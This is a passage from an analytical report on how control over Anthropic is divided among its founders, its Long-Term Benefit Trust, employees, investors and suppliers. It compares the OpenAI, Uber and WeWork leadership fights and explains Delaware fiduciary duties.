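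The founders' votes don't depend on their wealth either. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together the seven own roughly 10% of the company. All have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F vote.

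For now, the founders' own Class A shares give them votes on top of the 50.1%. If Class N makes up about a third of all the stock, as the holdings of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund suggest, the founders have around 15% of Class A. That adds another seven points, bringing their share of the general vote to about 57% when all seven founders agree.

Founders with a 2% financial stake and at least 50.1% of the votes would have a much wider gap between stake and votes than Zuckerberg has. At older dual-class companies, a wide gap went with more careless spending. But founders who have given away most of their shares would gain less from rushing out a risky product, so the gap could make the company either more or less safe.

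#### The charities' votes

Two charities that own Anthropic stock have signed irrevocable proxies, which let Dario Amodei vote their shares and which the charities cannot withdraw at will. These proxies hardly matter in an ordinary general vote, because the Class F share is already enough to win.

The proxies would matter more if the founders deadlocked. The founders' Class F share would then follow the Class A vote, so a block worth 2% of Class A would carry about two percentage points of the general vote instead of one. Amodei votes the charities' shares alone, whereas he needs three colleagues to direct the founders' share. The proxies would still matter if the founders' share ended, because Class A would then decide every general vote.

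The founders' pledges could make this arrangement more important. If they donated shares to charities on similar terms, they could give away a large part of their fortune and keep the shares' votes.

### If the trust's directors want to dismiss the chief executive

If Amodei moved Anthropic's best unreleased model to a private project, the trust's directors could stop him as long as all four of their seats were filled, whereas directors at SpaceX could not stop Musk. Under Delaware's default rules, four of seven directors are enough to hold a meeting, cancel the project and dismiss him. The founders couldn't protect him by replacing those directors, because the charter generally lets only the trust remove Class T directors.

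The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. Popular AI pointed out that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through directors. If the directors hesitated, the trust could replace them with people willing to act. That would be slow if the trust had no candidates ready, and it took months over Kreps's seat, which suggests it might not have any.

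A single vacancy on the board could keep Amodei in office as chief executive. Three trust-elected directors are too few to hold a meeting by themselves under the default rules, and if all six directors attended, a vote to remove him could tie three to three. Amodei could not break the tie, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest in a vote on his own job, but he would stay in office because a tied motion fails.

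Even a successful dismissal would not remove Amodei from the board. He is one of the directors elected by the general vote, so his fellow founders could keep him there, where he could argue for his return. As long as he stayed in the Founder LLC, he would also still help direct its votes.

### If the founders want to weaken the trust

The founders' majority in the general vote gives them little power over the trust. They can't vote out the directors it elects. They also can't outnumber those directors by adding seats, because the trust's directors must make up a majority of the board's authorised size. If the founders expanded the board from seven seats to eleven, the trust would have to elect at least six of the eleven directors.

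They could try to rewrite the charter, but the board would have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on changes that would damage its special rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The charter that loops examined also required the trust's consent, together with large majorities of several other classes, to convert Class T into ordinary stock.

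By the terms of the charter, then, the trust wins. Its weak point is the trust agreement, the separate document that created it.

#### Stein-Perlman's objection

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the trust might have no real power. He started by noting that Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and his colleagues, had written that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers. Anthropic had confirmed that this did not require the trustees' consent.

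Neither had published the size of the supermajority. If it was 90%, the trustees could probably ignore the override. If it was 60%, a few large investors and the founders might have been able to abolish the trust whenever it opposed them. Trustees who knew this might also avoid using their power, even if no one invoked the override. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

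The lawyers saw the same rule as a failsafe. No outsider elects the trustees, so somebody would need a way to stop them if they became incompetent or pursued a private agenda. That worry is reasonable, since these five people choose most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. But the rule can also be used against good trustees, and the larger the majority it requires, the harder it is to use.

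#### How far the filings answer it

Anthropic disclosed the trust's rules only shortly before its listing. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described them as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founder agreement with its prospectus, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The filing resolves Stein-Perlman's complaint that documents were missing, and investors and researchers can now hold Anthropic to the terms of both agreements.

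It does not remove the override. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. So Stein-Perlman was right that the trust's power has a limit, though the people who can impose it may not be the ones he expected. Amazon and Google have no general votes, and the public's shares cannot add up to a majority while the founders' share exists, so the trustees most need to worry about people inside the company.

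The employees' approval is a real condition. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they take the dangers of AI seriously, and some might back the trust against the founders in a dispute about safety. Class E gives employees a formal vote on certain limited matters, so they don't have to rely on petitions and threats to resign.

But the employees would not be neutral, because the founders run the company that pays and promotes them. Class E also lapses if its holder goes to work for a rival, as Rijo found in the exhibits. An employee who quits over safety and joins a competitor therefore has no vote in the dispute they left over, and those who stay are more likely to agree with the founders.

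This also changes the outcome of the first dispute. The trust's directors could dismiss Amodei but lose the trust's protection some weeks later if the other founders and the employees wanted him back. Anthropic's staff could help the founders reinstate him by voting, without having to revolt as OpenAI's staff did to get Altman back in 2023.

### If the trust and the founders act together

Together, the trust and the Founder LLC can elect every director. They can also pass any ordinary shareholder resolution, since the founders' share is enough for a majority. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

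If the trust and the founders both approved of a private use of Anthropic's models, public investors could sell their shares or go to court but could not outvote them. The trust and the founders could also amend the charter together, because the trust's directors could propose the amendment, the founders could supply a majority and the trust could consent on behalf of Class T. Employees could block the plan only if it involved a matter on which Class E votes.

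Getting both the founders and the trustees to agree is harder than persuading Zuckerberg or Musk, each of whom can decide alone. An insider would have to win over at least four founders and enough trustees to control the trust's choice of directors. The trustees would not gain financially from the plan, and they have reputations from long careers elsewhere. Still, the insider would need to persuade only a small number of people, and the founders have a lot of contact with the trustees.

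Even without an explicit alliance, the founders and managers could do what they liked with the company's computers if the trust failed to object. The trustees' alertness therefore matters as much as their legal powers.

### How independent the trustees are

In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them:

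- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, who joined in October

All four had substantial careers before they became involved with Anthropic, and none needs the position. That would help them considerably in a dispute with a powerful chief executive. But two had served for less than four months when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so they had little time to learn how the company works before it went public.

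None of the current trustees has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The original trustees included one specialist, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Trustees without that background can still ask hard questions, but they will be less able to tell when an answer from Anthropic's researchers is incomplete.

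#### A trustee who joined the company

The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He began overseeing the company's leaders as a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to work for them as Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced any decision he made as a trustee, and he gave up his seat when he took the post. But his move could lead other trustees to expect similar jobs. The ban on holding Anthropic stock is meant to keep trustees from profiting if the company puts growth ahead of its mission. A trustee who can expect a senior post, with the pay and shares that usually come with one, still has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders. Regulators often make officials wait a year or two before working for a company they supervised, and the trust could adopt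 the same rule.

Anthropic's part in choosing trustees raises a similar concern. The trustees make the final decision, but they consult the company first, and a candidate the founders strongly opposed would probably struggle to be chosen. Consultation also has an innocent purpose, since the trust needs people who can work with the company and have no conflicts of interest.

#### What the trustees get to know

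The trustees have no management role at Anthropic, so they learn what it is doing mostly from its managers and the directors they have elected. The charter in force in early October required the company to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask the directors it had elected to stop the transfer. But a private project on Anthropic's own computers might not count as a transfer, and a chief executive who wanted to hide it would be unlikely to warn the trust.

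The directors chosen by the trust are better placed to notice a small private project. One of them, Hastings, is the lead independent director, and two others, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. But all three have had other demanding careers, and Narasimhan was still running Novartis when he joined the board, so they could miss such a project as easily as OpenAI's safety committee could.

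The founders also have a strong position on the board. Daniela Amodei chairs it and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq would normally expect that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the trust has the right to elect most of the board, a power that exists to limit the company's leaders.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives outsiders a little more information. In it, the company assesses its progress toward its mission, and it plans to publish a report like this every year. The trust writes a short closing commentary, which gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree with the company in public.

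### Why Anthropic chose this design

Anthropic's case for the trust begins with a weakness in the public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must consider people outside the company, but shareholders usually still choose them. The law would support a director who delayed a profitable model to protect the public, but shareholders might vote that director out at the next election. The trust is meant to address this weakness by making most directors answerable to people who gain nothing from higher profits.

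The company gave a different reason for the founders' share in its prospectus, KSL reported, saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is close to Goshen and Hamdani's argument for founder control. The argument is somewhat persuasive here because Anthropic's founders built the company around a view of AI's dangers that many shareholders may not hold. It would be weaker if the founders came to see the mission differently, and the trust exists partly for that case.

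Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust fails. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock. The company said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Flexibility is useful for a structure that nobody has tried at this scale, but making the trust easier to adjust also makes it easier to weaken.

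In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), the host and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

Anthropic's structure deals well with one source of that pressure. Shareholders who want faster growth cannot replace the directors, so a board that held back a dangerous model could survive a collapse in the share price. But the people who can overrule the trust have a lot of money at stake. The founders each own about $20 billion of stock at the offer price, and many employees own shares too. If the trust's directors ordered a delay that halved the company's value, the founders and employees would lose a lot, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders' pledges only partly reduce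 that conflict, since a lower share price would also mean less money for the charities they want to support.

Even a board fully protected from shareholders would face pressure from competitors, and it could decide to take a risk because it believed a less careful company would otherwise get ahead. Anthropic told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and in Mowshowitz's reading, it will not slow down alone.

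## When boards and investors try to remove a founder or chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the dismissal of its chief executive in less than five days, although they had no vote on who ran the company. Investors pushed out founders with strong voting rights at Uber in 2017 and at WeWork in 2019. Formal control mattered less than usual in these cases because the people who supplied the companies' labour or money threatened to withdraw it.

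### Five days at OpenAI

A board of six governed the OpenAI nonprofit and, through it, the whole company. Three members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier in the year and had not been replaced, so four votes made a majority.

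On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and told him by video call. They also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as president. In its public statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board gave a single reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no example.

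Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three others, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, quit the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, had learned of the decision only minutes before the public. It told reporters that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

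On Saturday investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. His statement may have calmed customers, but it also ruled out most of the reasons that could have persuaded staff to accept the decision.

On Sunday, Altman returned to the office for talks. Murati pushed for his reinstatement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and that evening the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Around midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

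By Monday morning about 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. By that night more than 700 had signed, and about 95% of employees eventually did. Sutskever, who had said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, also signed.

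Shear did not defend the decision to remove Altman either, and threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Within four days, both people the board had chosen to replace Altman had refused to back its decision.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

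The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without seats on the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later.

### What the directors knew and what they published

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions but not a full report.

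WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

The review supports the view that the board's legal power was never in doubt. The review's judgment of Altman is harder to assess without the evidence behind it. The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had also joined the board under the deal that brought him back.

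Toner gave the directors' side in a podcast in May 2024. She said that they had stopped trusting Altman after he repeatedly withheld information from them, and that they acted in secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out. In her account, staff came to believe that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and some also feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

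In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until the board's membership made it possible.

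Sutskever also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a damaging misjudgment. The directors had 52 pages of accusations but gave staff only about a sentence of explanation. They may have wanted to protect executives who had confided in them, or feared a lawsuit. But Murati was already campaigning for Altman by Sunday, and the directors' silence left other staff with no reason to disagree with her.

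According to the same testimony, on the Saturday the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger did not happen. It might have given the board new managers, but it would have needed the cooperation of staff who were about to revolt.

### Why the board lost

Four things worked against the directors, and each made the others worse.

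Staff had leverage because they could leave together. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a salary and stock and can be replaced, but a company has little left to run if nearly everyone resigns. Each new signature also made the letter safer to sign, because the board could not punish 700 people.

Microsoft could take in OpenAI's researchers because it had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough money to match their pay. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", referring to OpenAI. Without a company able to take them in together, the researchers would probably have scattered among several companies, and the threat to continue the same work elsewhere would have been much less believable.

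This offer also changed what the dismissal could achieve. Staff wrote in their letter that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a nonprofit with a safety mission if destroying the company stops the work, but Altman was about to continue the work at Microsoft with most of the same people. The nonprofit would have had no authority over him there, so even directors who cared nothing about money had a good reason to give in.

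Altman's removal also put money at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Thrive had not yet paid, and staff had reason to expect that the sale would fail without Altman. Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of the billions it had promised, much of it as computing credit.

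Finally, the board did not explain its decision. A detailed account might have split the staff, since some employees had their own doubts about Altman. One case cannot show which cause was decisive. The timing suggests that the job offer mattered a lot, because only a handful of people had resigned by Friday night and the letter appeared within hours of Nadella's announcement. But by then staff had also waited all weekend for an explanation.

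#### How a second attempt would differ in 2026

OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, so organising a mass departure would take longer, and no partner could easily hire everyone. The few hundred people who train its best models could still leave together, though they will have less leverage if AI systems can do more of their work. Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's technology and remains an obvious place to go.

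The financial pressure has changed more. Employees have had several chances to sell shares since 2023, including a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025, so they depend less on any one sale. But OpenAI still spends more than it earns and may soon list on the stock market. If the board dismissed Altman shortly before a listing, employees and investors would again see a large payment at risk.

The last cause is the easiest for directors to remove. They could prepare a public explanation, find a successor who has seen the evidence and agrees with the decision, and speak to Microsoft first. But each additional person they tell might warn the chief executive. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret, which let them win the vote but left them without allies the next morning.

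### Travis Kalanick at Uber

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, lost his job as chief executive in June 2017. He owned about 10% of the stock and had about 16% of the votes, because some shares carried ten votes each. This was far less voting power than Zuckerberg or Musk has. But he also had the right to fill three of the board's eleven seats, including his own, and had allies among the other holders of ten-vote shares.

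Uber had been in crisis for months when investors tried to remove Kalanick. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company in February, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had sued Uber over trade secrets. Kalanick had begun a leave of absence a week before the investors acted.

On June 20 two partners of the venture capital firm Benchmark brought Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, a letter in Chicago demanding that he resign immediately. The five investors who had signed it together held more than a quarter of Uber's stock and about 40% of the votes, well above Kalanick's share but not a majority. According to the journalist Mike Isaac's book on Uber, they were prepared to make their demand public if he refused.

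That threat was serious because Uber had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016 and depended on investors for more money. A public fight with its best-known backers would have made it harder to raise that money and hire people. Kalanick spent the day arguing and looking for support, then resigned that evening.

When Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017, he kept his stock, his board seat and the right to fill two other seats. Benchmark, an investor, sued him in August to take those seats away, and in September he filled the two seats without consulting the other directors. The investors had removed him from running the company, but he still had some influence over who sat on the board that oversaw it.

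Kalanick lost the rest of his power at Uber when the board agreed in October 2017 to abolish the super-voting shares as part of a large investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. When the deal closed in January 2018, he sold nearly a third of his stake for about $1.4 billion. He sold the remainder and left the board at the end of 2019.

### Adam Neumann at WeWork

Adam Neumann had a stronger legal position. When his office-rental company, WeWork, published its prospectus in August 2019, his shares carried up to 20 votes each, which gave him a majority of the votes and the power to dismiss the whole board.

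WeWork lost about $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, so it could not run for long without new financing. Banks had agreed to lend it $6 billion, but only if the listing raised at least $3 billion. Investors who read the prospectus disliked the losses, Neumann's dealings with the company and his control over it. WeWork cut the votes on each of his shares from 20 to ten, but that didn't persuade them. In mid-September it postponed the listing and so lost the bank loan.

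SoftBank, the largest outside investor, then joined the directors who wanted Neumann to go. On September 24 he resigned as chief executive, reportedly voting for his own removal. He also accepted a cut to three votes per share, which ended his voting majority. He remained chairman for another month.

Neumann's personal debts added to the pressure. He had borrowed heavily from banks against his WeWork shares, so a collapse would have cost him much of his fortune as well as the company. In October, with WeWork a few weeks from running out of cash, SoftBank agreed to a rescue that valued it at about $8 billion, down from $47 billion in January. Neumann gave up his board seat and control of his votes. In return SoftBank offered to buy up to $970 million of his shares, pay him a $185 million consulting fee and lend him $500 million to repay his banks. (SoftBank later backed out of the share purchase,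 and a settlement in 2021 roughly halved the amount.)

In effect, SoftBank bought Neumann's control. As Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument would predict, he sold once the price was worth more to him than control. WeWork's lack of cash had made control almost worthless, because a majority of the votes in a bankrupt company would have left him little to command.

### When outsiders can overturn formal control

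In each case, the winning side controlled something the company could not do without for long. The winners used that leverage to restore a chief executive whom the board had lawfully dismissed at OpenAI, and to remove chief executives whom the ordinary rules protected at Uber and WeWork. Staff, investors and suppliers can therefore override formal control, but they will not necessarily side with the safer person.

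The leverage of investors and employees depends on whether they can withdraw together, whether they have somewhere better to go, and how long the company can manage without them. They have less leverage when the company pays its bills from its own profits or can quickly replace the people who leave. Meta and Alphabet earn large profits from advertising, so a group of investors could not put Zuckerberg in the position Neumann faced at WeWork by refusing to buy new shares.

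Three cases are a weak basis for a general rule. They are famous partly because the person with formal control lost, and disputes that such a person wins get less attention. Twitter is a counterexample. After Musk bought it in October 2022, he dismissed about half of the staff, and many others resigned when he demanded longer hours. By his own account, the workforce fell from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months. Advertisers left too, but the service kept running and Musk kept control.

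The cases also differ in ways that matter for AI companies. Uber shows less about founder control than WeWork does, because Kalanick never had a majority of the votes. Uber, WeWork and OpenAI were all losing money. No supplier acted only as a supplier in any of the cases, since Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud provider but also its investor and the prospective employer of its staff. The claim that suppliers can discipline an insider therefore has the least support.

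The speed of the response also matters. Kalanick resigned four months after Fowler's account, and Neumann almost six weeks after the prospectus. OpenAI's staff acted within days, but they were responding to a public announcement rather than a secret project.

### Lenders and suppliers at Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market filings show in unusual detail what partners can demand of a frontier AI company. Amazon and Google own large stakes but have no general voting rights, so any leverage they have comes from contracts and decisions about further business.

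| Partner | Further financing | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | It pays only the rent on chips leased from Broadcom, and a default can limit its use |
| Google | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 | Revenue targets, and conditions under certain other computing agreements |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |

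*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes Google's and Amazon's terms with Anthropic. Google can defer money tied to the revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has exceeded in the past. The total falls by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the listing. Amazon can recover some older loans by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

Broadcom, a chip maker, has the strongest remedies of the three. According to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, if Anthropic misses certain payments or breaks other terms, a large part of its lease obligations could fall due immediately and its access to the $42 billion would shrink at the same time. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

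Rijo found in the exhibits that Broadcom's loans to Anthropic carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues the notes during what the contract calls a Breach Period. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion in interest a year, which would be expensive for Anthropic but would not stop a determined chief executive.

The conditions in these accounts cover payment, revenue and the delivery of chips. None lets a partner choose a director, dismiss an executive or cancel a project. Anthropic redacted large parts of the contracts, including Google's revenue targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one.

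Ownership limits don't add much protection for Anthropic, because Amazon can waive its 12% cap and Google can waive its 14.99% cap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported in November that Amazon would exceed its cap.

#### What the partners would notice

Suppose Dario Amodei moved half of Anthropic's computers from paying customers to a private project. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $269.4 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft over the next decade, whether or not it uses the capacity. The three would still receive their minimum payments, so the project would give them little commercial reason to object.

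Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also lose money if Anthropic's sales fell, because they take a fee on sales through their cloud marketplaces. Cloud marketplaces, mainly theirs, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A long fall in revenue could also let Google defer its financing. But these effects would take months to appear, and a smaller project might not affect sales at all.

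Anthropic could also manage for some time without its partners' loans. Mowshowitz reported that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, while the three arrangements could provide at most $77 billion. The $131 billion is also nearly three times the longer-term computing costs that Cape Fear Advisors (2026) expects for the year to September 2027, which *Anthropic, Amended* puts at $45.8 billion. The stock market listing then raised tens of billions more.

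This cushion looks smaller beside Anthropic's total computing commitments, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts at $895.4 billion. Anthropic needs many years of strong revenue to pay for them, so its partners have more influence over its long-term plans than over its short-term decisions.

#### A supplier that can switch off the chips

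SpaceX can stop supplying Anthropic sooner than any of its other suppliers can. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX under two agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, and payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could withdraw all of this capacity by the end of May 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that the computers meant to replace it may not be ready.

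SpaceX would not need to give a reason, and its subsidiary xAI competes with Anthropic. So Musk, whom SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss, could take a large amount of computing power away from another frontier AI company, or threaten to do so to get something else. Withdrawing the computing power would cost SpaceX about $37 billion a year in revenue unless it found another customer or used the chips itself.

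Most suppliers would similarly hurt their own business by acting against a big customer. KSL reported that Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest customer for computing in 2027. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers, announcing new capacity from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX in May 2026 (Anthropic 2026), whereas OpenAI in 2023 relied heavily on one supplier, Microsoft. A supplier is more likely to raise prices or delay an expansion than to cut Anthropic off.

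Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's contracts in the same way, because OpenAI has not had to file them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, most without published cancellation terms. All of the roughly $300 billion it attributes to the cloud company Oracle comes from OpenAI, so Oracle would suffer badly if it tried to bring OpenAI down.

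#### Pressure on a cautious board

Commercial partners want Anthropic to grow, pay its bills and keep buying chips. They might help stop an insider whose private project damaged the business, but they would have much less reason to resist a profitable but dangerous release. Their contracts could also make caution more expensive.

If the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust held back a dangerous model and revenue fell below Google's targets, Google could delay its funding even though the directors had done what the trust elected them to do. The directors could ignore that pressure as long as Anthropic had plenty of cash, but the cash would also make it easier for a chief executive to ignore partners who objected to a private project.

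## What company law forbids a controlling insider to do

Directors, officers and controlling shareholders may not use a company's property for their own benefit on unfair terms, however many votes they have. Lenders and suppliers have to negotiate for any power over a company, but this rule applies automatically. In Delaware, almost any shareholder can ask a court to enforce it. In 2018, shareholders sued over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla and over privacy failures at Meta. Both cases took more than seven years. Musk kept all of his pay, and Meta's directors settled for less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought.

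### Care, loyalty and two standards of review

The duty of care requires directors and officers to inform themselves properly before they make a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. A controlling shareholder can vote as they like in most elections, but owes a duty of loyalty when using that control to make a deal with the company.

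Directors rarely pay for carelessness, because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have such a clause. A charter cannot exempt them from damages for disloyalty, so most serious lawsuits allege disloyalty.

Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. If the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. Meta's spending on data centres would almost certainly pass this test even if the company lost all the money. The rule exists because judges are no better at business than directors, and because directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would avoid risks worth taking.

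Deals between a company and its controller traditionally get a much stricter review, called entire fairness. The people who made the deal have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

### A loan of computing power

Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes and 13% of the stock in a listed Delaware company, and has it lend 20,000 AI chips to the founder's private venture for 180 days. The company could rent the chips to customers for $2 an hour each, but the venture pays 50 cents. The company gives up $1.50 per chip-hour, or about $130 million over 86.4 million chip-hours.

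If the founder declares the loan, directors can review it, and a listed company must disclose it to shareholders if it is worth more than $120,000. If the founder hides it, discovery depends on the engineers who schedule the jobs or finance staff who notice the missing revenue. Shareholders with a proper purpose can demand company records, but since 2025 this right has mostly covered formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which won't include a loan that never went to the board.

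A claim against the founder belongs to the company, so the board could sue, but the founder could replace the board. If the board doesn't sue, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for this at an ordinary company, so one share is enough.

But the shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the loan, and must either ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this test for excusing the request in 2021, in a case against Mark Zuckerberg and other directors. A pension fund wanted them to repay what Meta had spent on its abandoned 2016 plan for non-voting shares. The fund lost because it had not shown that enough of the directors were beholden to Zuckerberg.

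The founder is on both sides of the loan, so a court would apply the entire fairness standard unless the right people had approved the deal beforehand. A price of 50 cents would be very hard to defend when customers were paying $2.

A judge who heard of the loan early could order the company to stop it. Rescission, which cancels a deal and returns both sides to where they were, wouldn't work after 180 days, because nobody can give back used computing time. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) describes two alternatives. Rescissory damages are the cash equivalent of cancelling the deal, and disgorgement takes away what the disloyal person gained. If the venture used the chips to train a model that earned the founder $1 billion, disgorgement could cost the founder far more than the $130 million in lost rent.

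The money would go to the company, so a founder who paid $130 million would get back about $17 million through the 13% stake. Payment would not undo what the venture had already done with its model.

Delaware's courts can move fast when somebody brings them a problem in time. In July 2022, Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter. Twitter sued, and the Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, scheduled a trial for that October. Musk completed the purchase without a trial. But a shareholder who suspects a hidden loan lacks the signed contract and the board willing to sue that Twitter had.

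### Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla

In January 2018, when Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla, its board gave him options on new shares worth up to $55.8 billion. To earn them all, he had to raise Tesla's market value from roughly $50 billion to $650 billion and meet targets for revenue or profit. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73% of the votes. That June, Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, brought a derivative suit.

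Courts normally defer heavily to boards on pay, so *Tornetta v. Musk* depended on whether Musk controlled Tesla with barely a fifth of the votes. Kathaleen McCormick (2024), the head of the Court of Chancery, found that he did, at least for the decision on his pay, because he was also chief executive, chairman and founder and had close ties to the people negotiating with him.

The chair of the pay committee had known Musk for 15 years and testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Another negotiator, Antonio Gracias, had done business with him for over 20 years and now sits on SpaceX's board. Tesla's top lawyer, who carried messages between the two sides, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. McCormick cancelled the whole award. The shareholder vote didn't save it, because Tesla had told shareholders that key directors were independent and left out details of how those directors had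 agreed the terms.

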